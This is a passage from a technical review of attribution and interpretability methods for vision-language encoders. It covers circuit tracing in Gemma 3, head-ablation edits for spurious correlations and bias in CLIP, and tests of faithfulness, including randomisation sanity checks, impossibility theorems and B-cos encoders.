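The choice of baseline picture also affects the result, because a token's credit is proportional to the distance between its vector and its baseline vector. If the encoder gives plain white pictures and the plain black baseline similar vectors, the white picture will get almost no credit however the model uses it. Photographs probably have vectors further from the baseline, so part of the rise from 0.2% to 9.9% may reflect that distance. With a white baseline, the white picture's share would be exactly zero.

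Jiang and colleagues also used only 8 integration steps, compared with Captum's default of 50, which can make the credits inaccurate. For example, the function F(x) = min(10x, 1) rises from 0 to 1 in the first tenth of the interval from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the correct credit at x = 1 is 1. Eight equal steps give 0 if the software takes the gradient at the end of each step, and 1.25 if it takes it in the middle. Such errors can differ between picture and text, so they can change the split. The shares also add up absolute values, so positive and negative credits within the picture both increase its total instead of cancelling out.

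The study's main finding does not depend on any of this. Across 954 abstract words, Qwen2.5-VL's root-mean-square error rose from 0.77 with no picture to 1.07 with a retrieved ImageNet photograph. In a separate test of how easily words evoke images, photographs worsened people's ratings much less than the models'.

### Tracing circuits in Gemma 3

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) look for the concepts Gemma 3 4B uses to reach an answer, which heads and credit shares don't reveal. Gemma's SigLIP encoder turns a picture into 4,096 patches, which the model then pools into 256 vectors. For each of the language model's 34 layers, the team trained a transcoder that imitates the MLP with at most 48 active features at a time.

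The credit that feature s gets for activating a later feature t is

A = aₛ · wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the derivative of t's input with respect to it. The researchers hold attention weights and normalisation factors fixed, which makes the credits into each feature add up exactly. The price is that the credits can't explain why the model attended where it did. People then inspect the features and merge similar ones by hand to get a readable circuit.

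For a picture of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet", the circuit runs from general planet features to a feature that responds to both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance. Suppressing the visual Mars features and switching on Earth features from another run changed the later features and made the model answer "Earth". Features for space shuttles also became active, although the picture contained no shuttles.

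When shown a picture of a hand with six fingers, the model answered five, and "6" scored no higher than unrelated digits. Yang and colleagues found a path from the visual concept of a hand to the number five, but no feature for six. They can't tell whether SigLIP fails to encode the extra finger or the language model doesn't use it, because their circuit starts at the encoder's output. One way to find out would be to apply attribution to the encoder as well, with the logit for "6" as the output.

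The interventions ran on a copy of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so they are only indirect evidence about the original model. The study covers one model and gives no overall score for the circuits' accuracy. Computing the feature activations for a single graph took about 20 hours on a GPU.

### When pictures and words begin to align

Yang and colleagues report that features combining visual and verbal meaning appear only from about layer 20 of Gemma's language model. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues had reported in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (January 2026) that text and image representations align from the first layer of the same model.

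They took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at a given layer and subtracted the average vector for 100 other words. They then adjusted the pixels of a grey picture until its vector at that layer pointed in nearly the same direction. If GPT-5, which was not used to make the picture, recognised Jupiter in it, they counted the word and image representations as aligned.

At layer 1, when told the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about 70% of the seasons and half of the activities. There are only four seasons, so guessing would get a quarter of those right. Without the category, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals, at about 45%. Some pictures contained the written word instead of the thing it names.

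In Gemma, recognition fell to almost nothing at layers 15 and 20 and partly recovered in later layers. InternVL3 showed no such drop, so the drop may be specific to Gemma. Wybitul and colleagues stress that a failure could also come from the optimisation, so their figures are lower limits.

The two findings can both be right. Synthesising a picture shows that some image matches the word's direction, whereas a joint feature has to respond to ordinary pictures and text. Real photographs do show some alignment in the early layers, where the vector for "apple" was closer to photographs of apples than of oranges. But this weak overall similarity need not produce a single feature that responds to both images and text. Yang and colleagues also had trouble interpreting early features, many of which were never active, so they could have missed joint ones.

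Layer 1 is also early only within the language model. By then the picture has passed through all of SigLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, and through a connector trained to make SigLIP's output useful to Gemma.

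## Editing a model on the strength of its attributions

If an attribution identifies the right component, changing that component should change the predicted behaviour and little else. An edit can therefore test an attribution as well as improve a model. Measuring whether the edited classifier makes fewer mistakes is enough to show improvement, but testing the attribution also requires checking whether editing other components would have worked just as well.

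### Background heads and waterbirds

The Waterbirds dataset combines photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with backgrounds of water or land. Models often misclassify a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations a model classifies worst.

In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues read TextSpan's text descriptions of each attention head and manually marked the heads whose descriptions concerned places. They mean-ablated the direct effects of those heads and measured zero-shot accuracy. As a control, they ablated ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result.

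| Model | Unedited | Best of five random sets | Location heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-16 | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| L-14 | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| H-14 | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

The heads were chosen by their descriptions, not by searching for higher Waterbirds accuracy, so the experiment tests a prediction. Using the best of five random sets also makes the control harder to beat. But a random set gave the L-14 model 10 of the 25 points, so worst-group accuracy can rise substantially for reasons unrelated to labels about places.

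One possible reason is a shift in the boundary between the two classes. These invented accuracies show how it could happen:

| Edit | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Landbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 48% | 96% | 75% |
| Raise the waterbird score for every picture | 95% | 62% | 92% | 63% |
| Weaken the influence of the background | 82% | 62% | 92% | 80% |

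Both edits raise worst-group accuracy from 48% to 62%, but only the edit that weakens the background's influence narrows the accuracy gap between backgrounds for both kinds of bird. The accuracies of all four groups are therefore better evidence of an edit's effect than worst-group accuracy alone.

The gain was much larger in L-14 than in the other two models, perhaps because the pool of descriptions suits that model best.

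### Heads that respond to writing

CLIP may classify a photograph of a cat as a goose if someone has written "Goose" on it. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026) looks for the heads responsible in five OpenCLIP models. The researchers trained sparse features separately for each head in the last fifth of the layers, then scored the heads in two ways:

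- The clarity score measures how similar the pictures that activate a feature are to one another. A feature for Siamese cats has similar pictures, while a feature for writing may respond to a book, a bottle and a street sign. Low clarity therefore suggests writing.
- The text attribution score uses pictures with a strip of text along one side. It measures how far the gradient with respect to attention favours the strip over the rest of the picture.

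In each selected head, they made the class token attend only to itself, so the head no longer passed information from the patches to that token. The table shows average accuracy at naming the object. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT contain images of objects with misleading words.

| Heads selected by | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
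| Clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

The largest single gain was 46.9 points, for H-14 on Disentangling. The paper's abstract gives the loss on ordinary pictures as up to 1%. That is true of the average, but the largest model, bigG-14, lost 3.3 points with heads selected by clarity. Muting a head only when its output was unusually large reduced that loss to 0.4 points.

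This experiment has the best control of the six. For each model, the researchers muted 20 random sets of heads, each the same size as the set selected by clarity and drawn from the same late layers. On ImageNet pictures with added words, muting the random sets changed accuracy by between −5.1 and +7.9 points on average, depending on the model, while muting the selected heads raised it by 12.8 to 23.3. The selected heads beat the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in bigG-14. If the selected heads were no better than random ones, the chance of beating all 20 sets would be 1 in 21 for each model. Muting the random sets also lowered accuracy more on ordinary pictures, by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average.

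What the heads detect is less clear. Scores computed with scrambled letter shapes ranked the heads in a similar order to scores computed with real words (rank correlation 0.98 in B-16 and 0.79 in H-14), so the heads seem to respond to the look of writing whether or not it is readable. In B-16, scores computed with a blank border predicted the effect of muting each head about as well as scores computed with real words, so some of that model's "text" heads may respond to borders in general.

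It is also unclear how much else the edit changes. Muting these heads should make it harder for CLIP to use relevant text, such as a shop sign or a product label, but the researchers leave measuring that loss to future work.

The method worked less well on the image encoders of models that write text. In Gemma 3 12B, muting the selected heads raised accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7% on the easy set of pictures with misleading words, but muting a random set of heads raised it to 51.8%. Muting the selected heads worked better than muting random ones only on the hard set, where accuracy was 46.9% rather than 46.0%, and the unedited model scored 46.7%. In InternVL3.5 8B, muting the selected heads changed almost nothing. Evidently, a head can score high for text even when the model's answers don't depend on that head.

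### Heads linked to gender and age

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (March 2026) studies an L-14 model that classifies 25,416 photographs of people into 42 occupations. The unedited model recognised 37% of male doctors but 13% of female doctors, and classified 78% of the female doctors as nurses.

The researchers compared each head's average output for an occupation with text embeddings for that occupation and for gender and age groups. A head became a candidate if its output matched one demographic description clearly better than the others and was also related to the occupation. To set the thresholds for these two criteria, they tried 2,400 pairs, ablated the resulting heads each time, and kept the pair that reduced bias most without lowering accuracy. For gender, this left four heads in layers 21 to 23.

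The measure of bias was Cramér's V, which is zero when predictions are unrelated to gender and rises as the relation strengthens. Mean-ablating the four heads lowered V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. Ablating ten random sets of heads, matched by layer, left V at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

Most of the effect on doctors came from one head:

| Heads ablated | Women classified as doctors | Women classified as nurses | Men classified as doctors | Men classified as nurses |
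|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 78.2% | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| Head 4 in layer 23 | 26.3% | 60.9% | 38.3% | 37.8% |
| All four | 29.6% | 55.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |

Predictions for women changed much more than those for men, as one would expect if these heads made the model more likely to label female doctors as "nurse". But accuracy on real nurses fell by 5.4 points, and accuracy also fell for 7 of the 19 occupations with significant gender bias. The researchers therefore recommend using ablation to diagnose bias, not to remove it.

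The random control is weaker than it looks, because the random sets did not go through the same search. The selected heads were the best result from 2,400 threshold settings, tested on the same photographs used for the final measurement. Since one head has such a large effect, a search for lower bias might have found that head even with uninformative scores. A fairer control would shuffle the scores among the heads, repeat the search, and compare the best results.

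The researchers acknowledge the risk of circularity, but argue that the search chose thresholds, not individual heads, and that TextSpan separately produced descriptions such as "A photo of a woman" for head 4 in layer 23. These descriptions support the link between the head and gender, but only a test on new photographs could show how much of the improvement carries over to them.

The same procedure found three heads for age, but ablating them barely changed V, from 0.224 to 0.222. Among guards, the occupation with the largest age gap, V rose slightly. The researchers suggest that information about age is spread more widely through the model, though they accept that their way of ranking heads may work badly for age. The failed edit is consistent with both explanations. The guard result is also uncertain because only 29 of the guards were in the oldest group, so one changed prediction moves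 that group's accuracy by 3.4 points.

### Red colouring and melanoma

Dreyer and colleagues (2025) edited a classifier instead of the encoder. They trained it to separate melanoma from other skin lesions using embeddings from WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP model for skin images. When they attributed the classifier's output to sparse features, two of the most influential features for "not melanoma" represented red or pink colouring in the background.

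They first tested this by adding red to the pictures, which lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. This fits the attribution, which implies that red should make the classifier answer "not melanoma" more often, whether or not that is correct. But recolouring a picture can change many features at once, so the test is stronger evidence for the link to redness than for the importance of any single feature.

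They then retrained the classifier while leaving the encoder unchanged. They estimated the direction d along which embeddings change when the red feature becomes more active, and added random amounts of d to the training embeddings. A simple case with squared error shows why this helps. If w holds the classifier's weights, x is an embedding, y is its label and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ², then

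average of (y − w·(x + εd))² = (y − w·x)² + σ²(w·d)²

The last term penalises the classifier for using direction d and is zero only when w is perpendicular to d. After retraining, adding red to the pictures lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

The encoder still represents redness, but the classifier relies on it much less. Dreyer and colleagues compare the new classifier with the ordinary one. Adding noise along an unrelated direction would be a useful further control, because it would show how much of the improvement depends on choosing the red feature.

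As a side effect, the retraining made the red feature count as evidence for melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues consider this valid if the feature responds to redness in the lesion itself, but the classifier would have a new fault if the feature still responds to the background.

### Consistent heads, accuracy and bias

The Waterbirds experiment used labels to choose heads for one fault. In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) asked whether heads with clearer labels matter more in general. They labelled the heads in the last four layers of six CLIP models with TextSpan and ChatGPT, as in the 2024 comparison of the same models. Three language models then judged whether each of a head's five descriptions fitted its label. The head's Concept Consistency Score is the number of descriptions that all three accepted.

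Disabling the heads that scored 5 usually did more damage than disabling those that scored 0 or 1. In OpenAI's B-16 model, disabling the high-scoring heads cut accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, from 49.9% to 25.5%, while disabling the low-scoring ones cut it to 47.3%. But the comparison is uneven because this model has ten high-scoring heads and only four low-scoring ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, disabling the low-scoring heads did more damage in three of the six models.

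A fairer control disabled random sets of as many heads as the high-scoring group, and this reduced accuracy less than disabling the high-scoring group did. Matching the layers also matters, because late heads contribute most of the embedding, so disabling a high-scoring head would easily have more effect than disabling a random early one.

A test on particular concepts gives better evidence for the labels. Disabling the location heads in OpenAI's B-16 model lowered its accuracy at recognising which country a photograph shows from 22.8% to 14.1%, as their label would predict, while disabling heads for unrelated concepts had little effect.

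Madasu and colleagues also argue that high-scoring heads are the main source of social bias. They matched portraits with the names of 104 occupations and measured skew, which is how over-represented the most favoured group is among the top matches. Disabling the high-scoring heads lowered gender skew in all six models, by 0.1 to 3.9 points, and race skew in five of them. On a second dataset, gender skew fell from 4.05 to 1.22 in OpenAI's B-32 model but rose from 0.81 to 2.03 in its B-16 model.

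The skew results have no random control, which matters because damaging a model can by itself reduce skew. A model that ranked portraits at random would show each group in roughly its usual proportion, and so would have little skew. To attribute the skew to the high-scoring heads in particular, one would have to show that removing them reduces skew more than removing other heads does when the loss of accuracy is the same.

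### Improvement without an attribution

*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (July 2025) improves CLIP without explaining what any head does. The method uses about 1,000 captioned pictures to search for heads whose suppression makes true captions stand out more from false ones. One version uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best sets of heads found so far. The edit divides each selected head's attention to image patches by ten and then rescales its attention weights.

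The genetic algorithm suppressed 31% of the heads in a "Base" model and 40% in a "Huge" one. The "Base" model's average recall when searching COCO pictures by caption rose from 58.9% to 61.5%. The largest gain in the paper, 11.1 points, was in a Chinese-language CLIP. Side effects were worse on unfamiliar material, and the share of correct first results fell from 17.1% to 14.6% on pictures of computer code, calculations and Chinese text. The researchers compare their edits with the unedited model and with ordinary fine-tuning, but not with suppressing random sets of heads of the same size.

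Since a plain search can find such large improvements, better performance after an edit doesn't confirm the attribution behind it. An attribution is better supported when it correctly predicts something more specific, such as which groups or abilities will change and in which direction.

The experiments also show how selection can inflate a result. In one test, the researchers suppressed heads one at a time, then combined every suppression that had improved recall on a validation set. The combination raised recall by 2.6 points on that set, but by only 1.5 on a separate test set. In the genetic search, the score on the pictures used for selection kept improving through the last 30% of the rounds, while performance on new pictures had levelled off. The gender-bias result could also shrink on new photographs.

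### A handle is not a location

A controlled edit on new data can show that a behaviour depends on a component, but other components may do the computation behind it. Suppose an early layer detects water and a late head copies that information into the class token, which raises the similarity score for "waterbird". Ablating the late head removes the influence of the background, even though the head did none of the detecting. Editing the late head is a useful way to change the behaviour, and ablating the early detector would have worked too.

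Several components can also contribute to the same function. In the B-16 model of the typography experiment, the attribution for one head covered the word "cauliflower" in one picture but missed "pot" in another. The attribution for a different head covered "pot" but only part of "cauliflower". Muting both heads helps with both pictures, but neither head is the only place where CLIP detects writing.

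Activation patching would give more specific evidence than ablation. In the Waterbirds case, researchers could run the model on a picture of a waterbird on land, but replace the location heads' outputs with those for the same bird on water. If those heads carry the background's influence, the scores should move towards those for the water picture. Swapping the backgrounds of two land pictures should change the scores much less. Patching earlier layers in the same way would help show where information about the background first appears.

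## Whether the attributions are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produces the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In the earlier example of a tennis racket that CLIP recognises partly from the court, a map highlighting only the racket would be plausible but unfaithful.

To make faithfulness testable, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, split it into two conditions:

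- Agreement: the attribution predicts how much an intervention will change the output before anyone runs the altered model. If Δ is the real change and Δ̂ the predicted one, |Δ − Δ̂| must stay within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: the intervention puts the model in a state that its training prepared it for.

Under this definition, an attribution is faithful only for a particular set of interventions. In the three-component model used earlier to define ablation, zero-ablating A while freezing C lowers the output by 8, so a score of 8 for A is correct. If C can change in response, the output falls by only 4, and the score is twice the actual drop.

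CLIP rarely meets the validity condition, because its training never included missing heads, zeroed features or blacked-out patches. SigLIP 2 comes closer to meeting it for patches, because the later part of its training included partly masked images. Madsen and colleagues trained their language model, Steerling-8B, to meet the condition by masking random words throughout training, so a mask always represents missing information.

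Deleting heads may not validly explain why the intact model gave a high score, because part of any drop in the score may come from the unusual state that the deletion creates. This matters little to someone who plans to use the model without those heads.

Madsen and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of attribution scores from the accuracy of the labels attached to them. If an internal variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender, an attribution may predict exactly what happens when someone changes the variable, but the label will still mislead. A head labelled "colour" likewise needs separate checks of its effect and its description.

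### Deleting and inserting parts

Deletion and insertion curves directly test whether attributions agree with the model's behavior, but these tests usually lack validity. Almost no images on the web look like a picture with half its patches blacked out, so a falling score may only mean that CLIP handles such pictures badly.

A milder replacement reduces this problem. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) fill each deleted region from a blurred copy of the picture, much as mean-ablation gives a component an ordinary value instead of zero. But as with a blurred baseline, a region that matters for its colour will seem unimportant.

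Another remedy is to make the altered pictures familiar by training on them. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes a test called remove-and-retrain, in which researchers delete the highest-ranked pixels from the training pictures, train new classifiers on what remains, and measure how far accuracy falls. But the new classifiers are not the model the attribution was meant to explain. If the original model recognises birds only by their beaks, a correct attribution will rank the beaks highest, and the test will delete them. If the new classifiers then learn to recognise birds by their feet, they may lose little accuracy, and the correct attribution will fail the test. Retraining CLIP on hundreds of millions of altered pairs would also be very expensive.

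Deletion tests also favour methods that learn from the same kind of alteration, as FIxLIP and COAR do. LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs on randomly masked pictures, may be another case. In the supplement to *Align Once to Explain*, its ranking made the class probability fall fastest on SigLIP 2. This advantage is legitimate if the question is what masking does. To find out whether the ranking holds more widely, researchers could fit LIME with one kind of replacement and test it with another, such as a realistic background painted over the deleted region.

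### Randomising the weights

An attribution that stays the same when the model's learned weights are replaced with random ones can't describe what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomising a classifier's weights, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the new maps with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

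When the model's weights were randomised, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in several blocks of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps, and the ranking of pixels by absolute credit stayed similar. But when they ranked the pixels by signed credit, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

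The outline survives because integrated gradients multiplies each averaged gradient by the input's distance from the baseline. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that this factor carries the picture's structure into the map whatever the weights are. With a black baseline, the black background of a handwritten digit gets zero attribution in every network, so the digit's shape always shows. The same could happen with mean absolute conductance, which has a similar factor and discards signs. Computing it on a CLIP encoder with random weights would show how much of a layer profile comes from training.

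Binder and colleagues object that the randomisation test can reward bad methods. Adebayo and colleagues compared some of their maps with SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If a method returns fresh random noise each time, σ_AB is about zero and so is the measured similarity. Noise therefore passes the test almost perfectly, and a method with noisy maps has an advantage over one with smooth maps.

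The randomisation test can also penalise a faithful method. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, because the network's skip connections carry information around that layer. A faithful map should therefore change little as well. CLIP's vision transformers have a skip connection around every attention step and every MLP, so randomising a single layer would be a weak test of an attribution method on these models.

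Guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation test but did better than integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image. These results are compatible because a method that highlights edges and textures can find pixels that most classifiers need without using much of what the classifier being explained has learned.

Whether a trained and a random model give different maps also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports tests on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave clearly different maps for a random model. Ordinary photographs often have just one object to highlight, so a trained and a random model may give similar maps.

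In later applications to vision transformers, the result depended heavily on how similarity was measured. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention layers of DeiT-Small and found that this destroyed the maps, as judged by eye. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that maps from before and after randomisation were more similar by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation. The measures differed even more in *qZACH-ViT* (2026). After full randomisation, a model's built-in map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the overlap between their top 10% of patches was 0.109, about what chance would give.

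Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps with no negative values. The maps (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but a rank correlation of −0.5. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports rank correlation and a measure of local gradient directions, but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objections to it.

These experiments all used image classifiers. For an image-text encoder, a similar test to the shuffled-label one takes less compute because it keeps the model and changes the caption. The SigLIP maps that highlighted the same background areas whatever the caption fail this test, because they can't explain why one caption scored higher than another. An attribution that passes either kind of test responds to the model or the caption, but it may still be incorrect.

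### Good maps from a bad model

Comparing attributions with object outlines mainly measures plausibility and can't show what the model used inside the outline. Zhao and colleagues infer from one Grad-ECLIP explanation that yellow is the dominant cue when CLIP matches a banana to the word "banana". But the banana's colour and shape occupy the same patches, so highlighting those patches can't show which of the two the model used. Recolouring the banana and measuring the change in score would test the effect of colour separately.

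Grad-ECLIP also provides an example of maps that are better than the model behind them. It merges the attention heads in the image encoder's last layer before computing a map, and Cui and Fan compared the scores of the original and merged models for two pictures and their captions:

| Picture | Caption | Original CLIP | Merged heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Its own | 29.10 | 17.55 |
| Second | Its own | 35.06 | 17.50 |
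| First | The other picture's | 14.11 | 15.71 |
| Second | The other picture's | 16.26 | 22.53 |

The merged model scores the wrong caption higher for the second picture, yet the maps computed from that model highlight the right objects. In response, Cui and Fan propose the principles that an interpretation should describe the original model and that its quality should match the model's performance.

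The second principle is too strong if it means that weak models must have messy maps, because a model may find the right region and still fail to connect it with the right word. The principle is more convincing when applied to the size of the credits. If an attribution satisfies completeness, its total shrinks as the match gets weaker. A heat map rescaled to run from 0 to 1 loses this information and looks equally strong for a score of 17 and a score of 35. A sharp map is therefore not evidence that the model performs well.

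The grid version of the pointing game is a better test than a single outline because the other pictures in the grid show other classes, so evidence for the named class should come mostly from one cell. But the score depends on the model as well as the attribution method. *Align Once to Explain* (Maser et al.) applied LeGrad and integrated gradients to a modified version of DINOv3, and both scored much higher than on the original.

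### When methods agree

Agreement between two attribution methods is evidence that they are faithful only if they could have disagreed. Attention-ECLIP reproduces Grad-ECLIP's maps because the two perform the same calculation in a different order. Adebayo and colleagues mention a similar equivalence. In networks with ReLU activations and no biases, one version of DeepLIFT and one of layer-wise relevance propagation both reduce to input times gradient when the baseline is zero. Under those conditions, matching maps from all three methods would amount to one piece of evidence.

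The overlap between TextSpan and SITH is stronger support for the attributions, because the two methods start from different evidence. Disagreement between methods also needs careful interpretation, since direct and total effects can rank components differently without either being wrong.

Some disagreements come from the model or the training run. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two correlated inputs with equal effects and symmetric causal roles. For every model in which one input ranks first, there is an equally accurate model in which the other does. In simulations, the order flipped between models about half the time. Each ranking can be correct for its own model, but neither supports a general claim about what such models learn.

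Sparse features add another source of variation. Madsen and colleagues cite 2026 work in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points learned different features from the same network, and random autoencoders matched trained ones on some editing tests. If a CLIP score appears to depend on a feature for "red background", a second autoencoder should learn a feature with a similar role. Otherwise, the feature may reflect the autoencoder more than CLIP.

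### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

There is also a mathematical limit on what integrated gradients can reveal. Take three functions of a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1:

| Function | Credit for x | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | Output rises |
| min(2x, 1) | 1 | No change |
| 2x up to 0.75, then 3 − 2x | 1 | Output falls |

Completeness requires the credit to equal F(1) − F(0), which is 1 in every row. So a user can't tell from the credit whether increasing x would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

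Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general impossibility theorem for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear in their sense if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. The theorem covers both integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

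Suppose a user wants to distinguish two possible behaviours near an input, such as rising and falling, and must decide from the attribution alone. Let p be the chance of a correct answer in the worst case among rising models, and q the same for falling models. The theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1

A coin toss also reaches 1, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof builds one model of each kind, both with the same attribution, as in the table.

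It needs two assumptions. The baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, which is nearly always true of a black image. The class of possible models must also include models that behave in any chosen way near the input and are simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions exactly. CLIP's smooth activation functions can only approximate them, but a close approximation creates the same practical difficulty.

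The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions might predict better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three sets of small images, then tested whether attributions could predict the effect of moving one feature by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they don't rule out better results for larger regions or for components.

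The theorem does not apply to gradients because they are not complete. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes, as the slopes of 1, 0 and −2 in the three functions show. They can be unreliable for large changes, which is why attribution patching needs real patching as a check.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the theorem for input features, but much of it also applies to components. A hidden layer is the input to the rest of the network, so integrated gradients applied directly to that layer faces the same limit whenever the remaining network is rich enough. The limit also applies to conductance. If a network's first layer only copies its input, the conductance of each copy equals the input's integrated-gradients credit, so conductance cannot distinguish the three functions above either.

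The limit no longer applies near the output. The computation after CLIP's final class token is a fixed, known function rather than a rich class of possible models, so researchers can calculate the effect of any change exactly. Direct effects are also safe to use as long as nobody mistakes them for total effects.

Completeness does not guarantee that an input's credit equals the effect of ablating it. For F = x₁x₂ with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives each input a credit of 0.5, but setting either one to 0 lowers the output by 1.

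Bilodeau and colleagues' alternative is to define the question precisely and then run the model repeatedly. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, then n random trials within a distance δ will detect a feature that can move the output by ε with probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give a 92% guarantee for a single feature. A similar guarantee for ten pixels changing together takes an estimated 20,000 trials, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct testing is therefore practical for a few suspected components, but not for every combination of heads.

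### Encoders with exact explanations

Instead of explaining a finished encoder, researchers can build one whose output is an exact sum of contributions from its input. B-cos networks do this by replacing each linear unit with

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · (ŵ · x)

where x is the unit's input, w its weights and ŵ the same weights scaled to length 1. With B = 2, the unit responds strongly only when its input points in nearly the same direction as its weights. For any given input, the cosine is just a number, so the unit acts as a linear map. Combining the maps of all the layers gives y = W(x)x, where W(x) is a matrix that depends on the picture. The units have no biases, so nothing is left over.

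*B-cosification* (2024) describes a way to convert existing networks, including CLIP, but it worked poorly on vision transformers. In *Align Once to Explain*, Maser, Gairola and colleagues (2026) improved the conversion with a method called ALOE. They start from SigLIP 2's weights, swap in B-cos units, and train the new encoder to reproduce SigLIP 2's final embedding and its patch states at three depths. Training uses about 15 million unlabeled images and leaves SigLIP 2's text encoder unchanged. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

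| Encoder | SigLIP 2 | Older conversion | ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-16 | 78.07% | 61.01% | 77.20% |
| L-16 | 82.28% | – | 81.97% |
| So400m, patches of 16 pixels | 82.56% | – | 82.39% |

So400m is a size of encoder with about 400 million parameters. The cost in accuracy is less than one point at every size.

ALOE also removes the problem of black pixels getting no credit. It describes each pixel by six numbers: the red, green and blue values, and one minus each of them. A black pixel is therefore (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and can contribute like any other.

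In the grid pointing game, ALOE's B-16 encoder put 81.0% of its positive credit in the correct cell. The best conventional method tried on SigLIP 2 scored 54.4%, and integrated gradients scored 38.8%. In a separate study with DINOv3 models, 41 people compared pairs of maps and preferred ALOE's to every alternative. They liked LIME's maps least, although LIME's ranking had done best on the deletion test with SigLIP 2. Preference and deletion tests may therefore favour different methods, though these results come from different models.

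B-cos contributions can sum exactly to the output without being faithful in Madsen and colleagues' sense, because they hold W(x) fixed, and W(x) changes when the input does. For example, a B-cos unit with ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) and input (4, 3) has a dot product of 4.8 and a cosine of 0.96, so its output is 4.61, to which each input contributes 2.30. Setting the second input to 0 changes the cosine to 0.6 and the output to 1.44, a drop of 3.17 rather than 2.30.

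The explanation is also exact only for the converted encoder. ALOE's model is trained to imitate SigLIP 2, but similar accuracy doesn't show that the two reach their scores in the same way. This hardly matters to someone who uses the ALOE encoder itself, but someone who wants to know why SigLIP 2 matched a picture with a caption would still need to test ALOE's map on SigLIP 2.

### Which test fits which claim

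Most claims about components concern both their effect and their meaning, and a suitable test has to cover both. For a claim about a word w and a region r, s(w, r) is the score when both are present, and 0 replaces whichever is missing.

| Claim | Test that could support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| "This head carries colour" | Replace the head's output with its output on a recoloured copy of the picture. Colour captions should respond, other captions should not, and other heads in the layer should have less effect | A list of colour words from TextSpan |
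| "This layer matters most" | Choose an output and a reference state, ablate each layer and let later layers respond. Repeat with another reference and with random changes of the same size | Mean absolute conductance, or direct effects alone |
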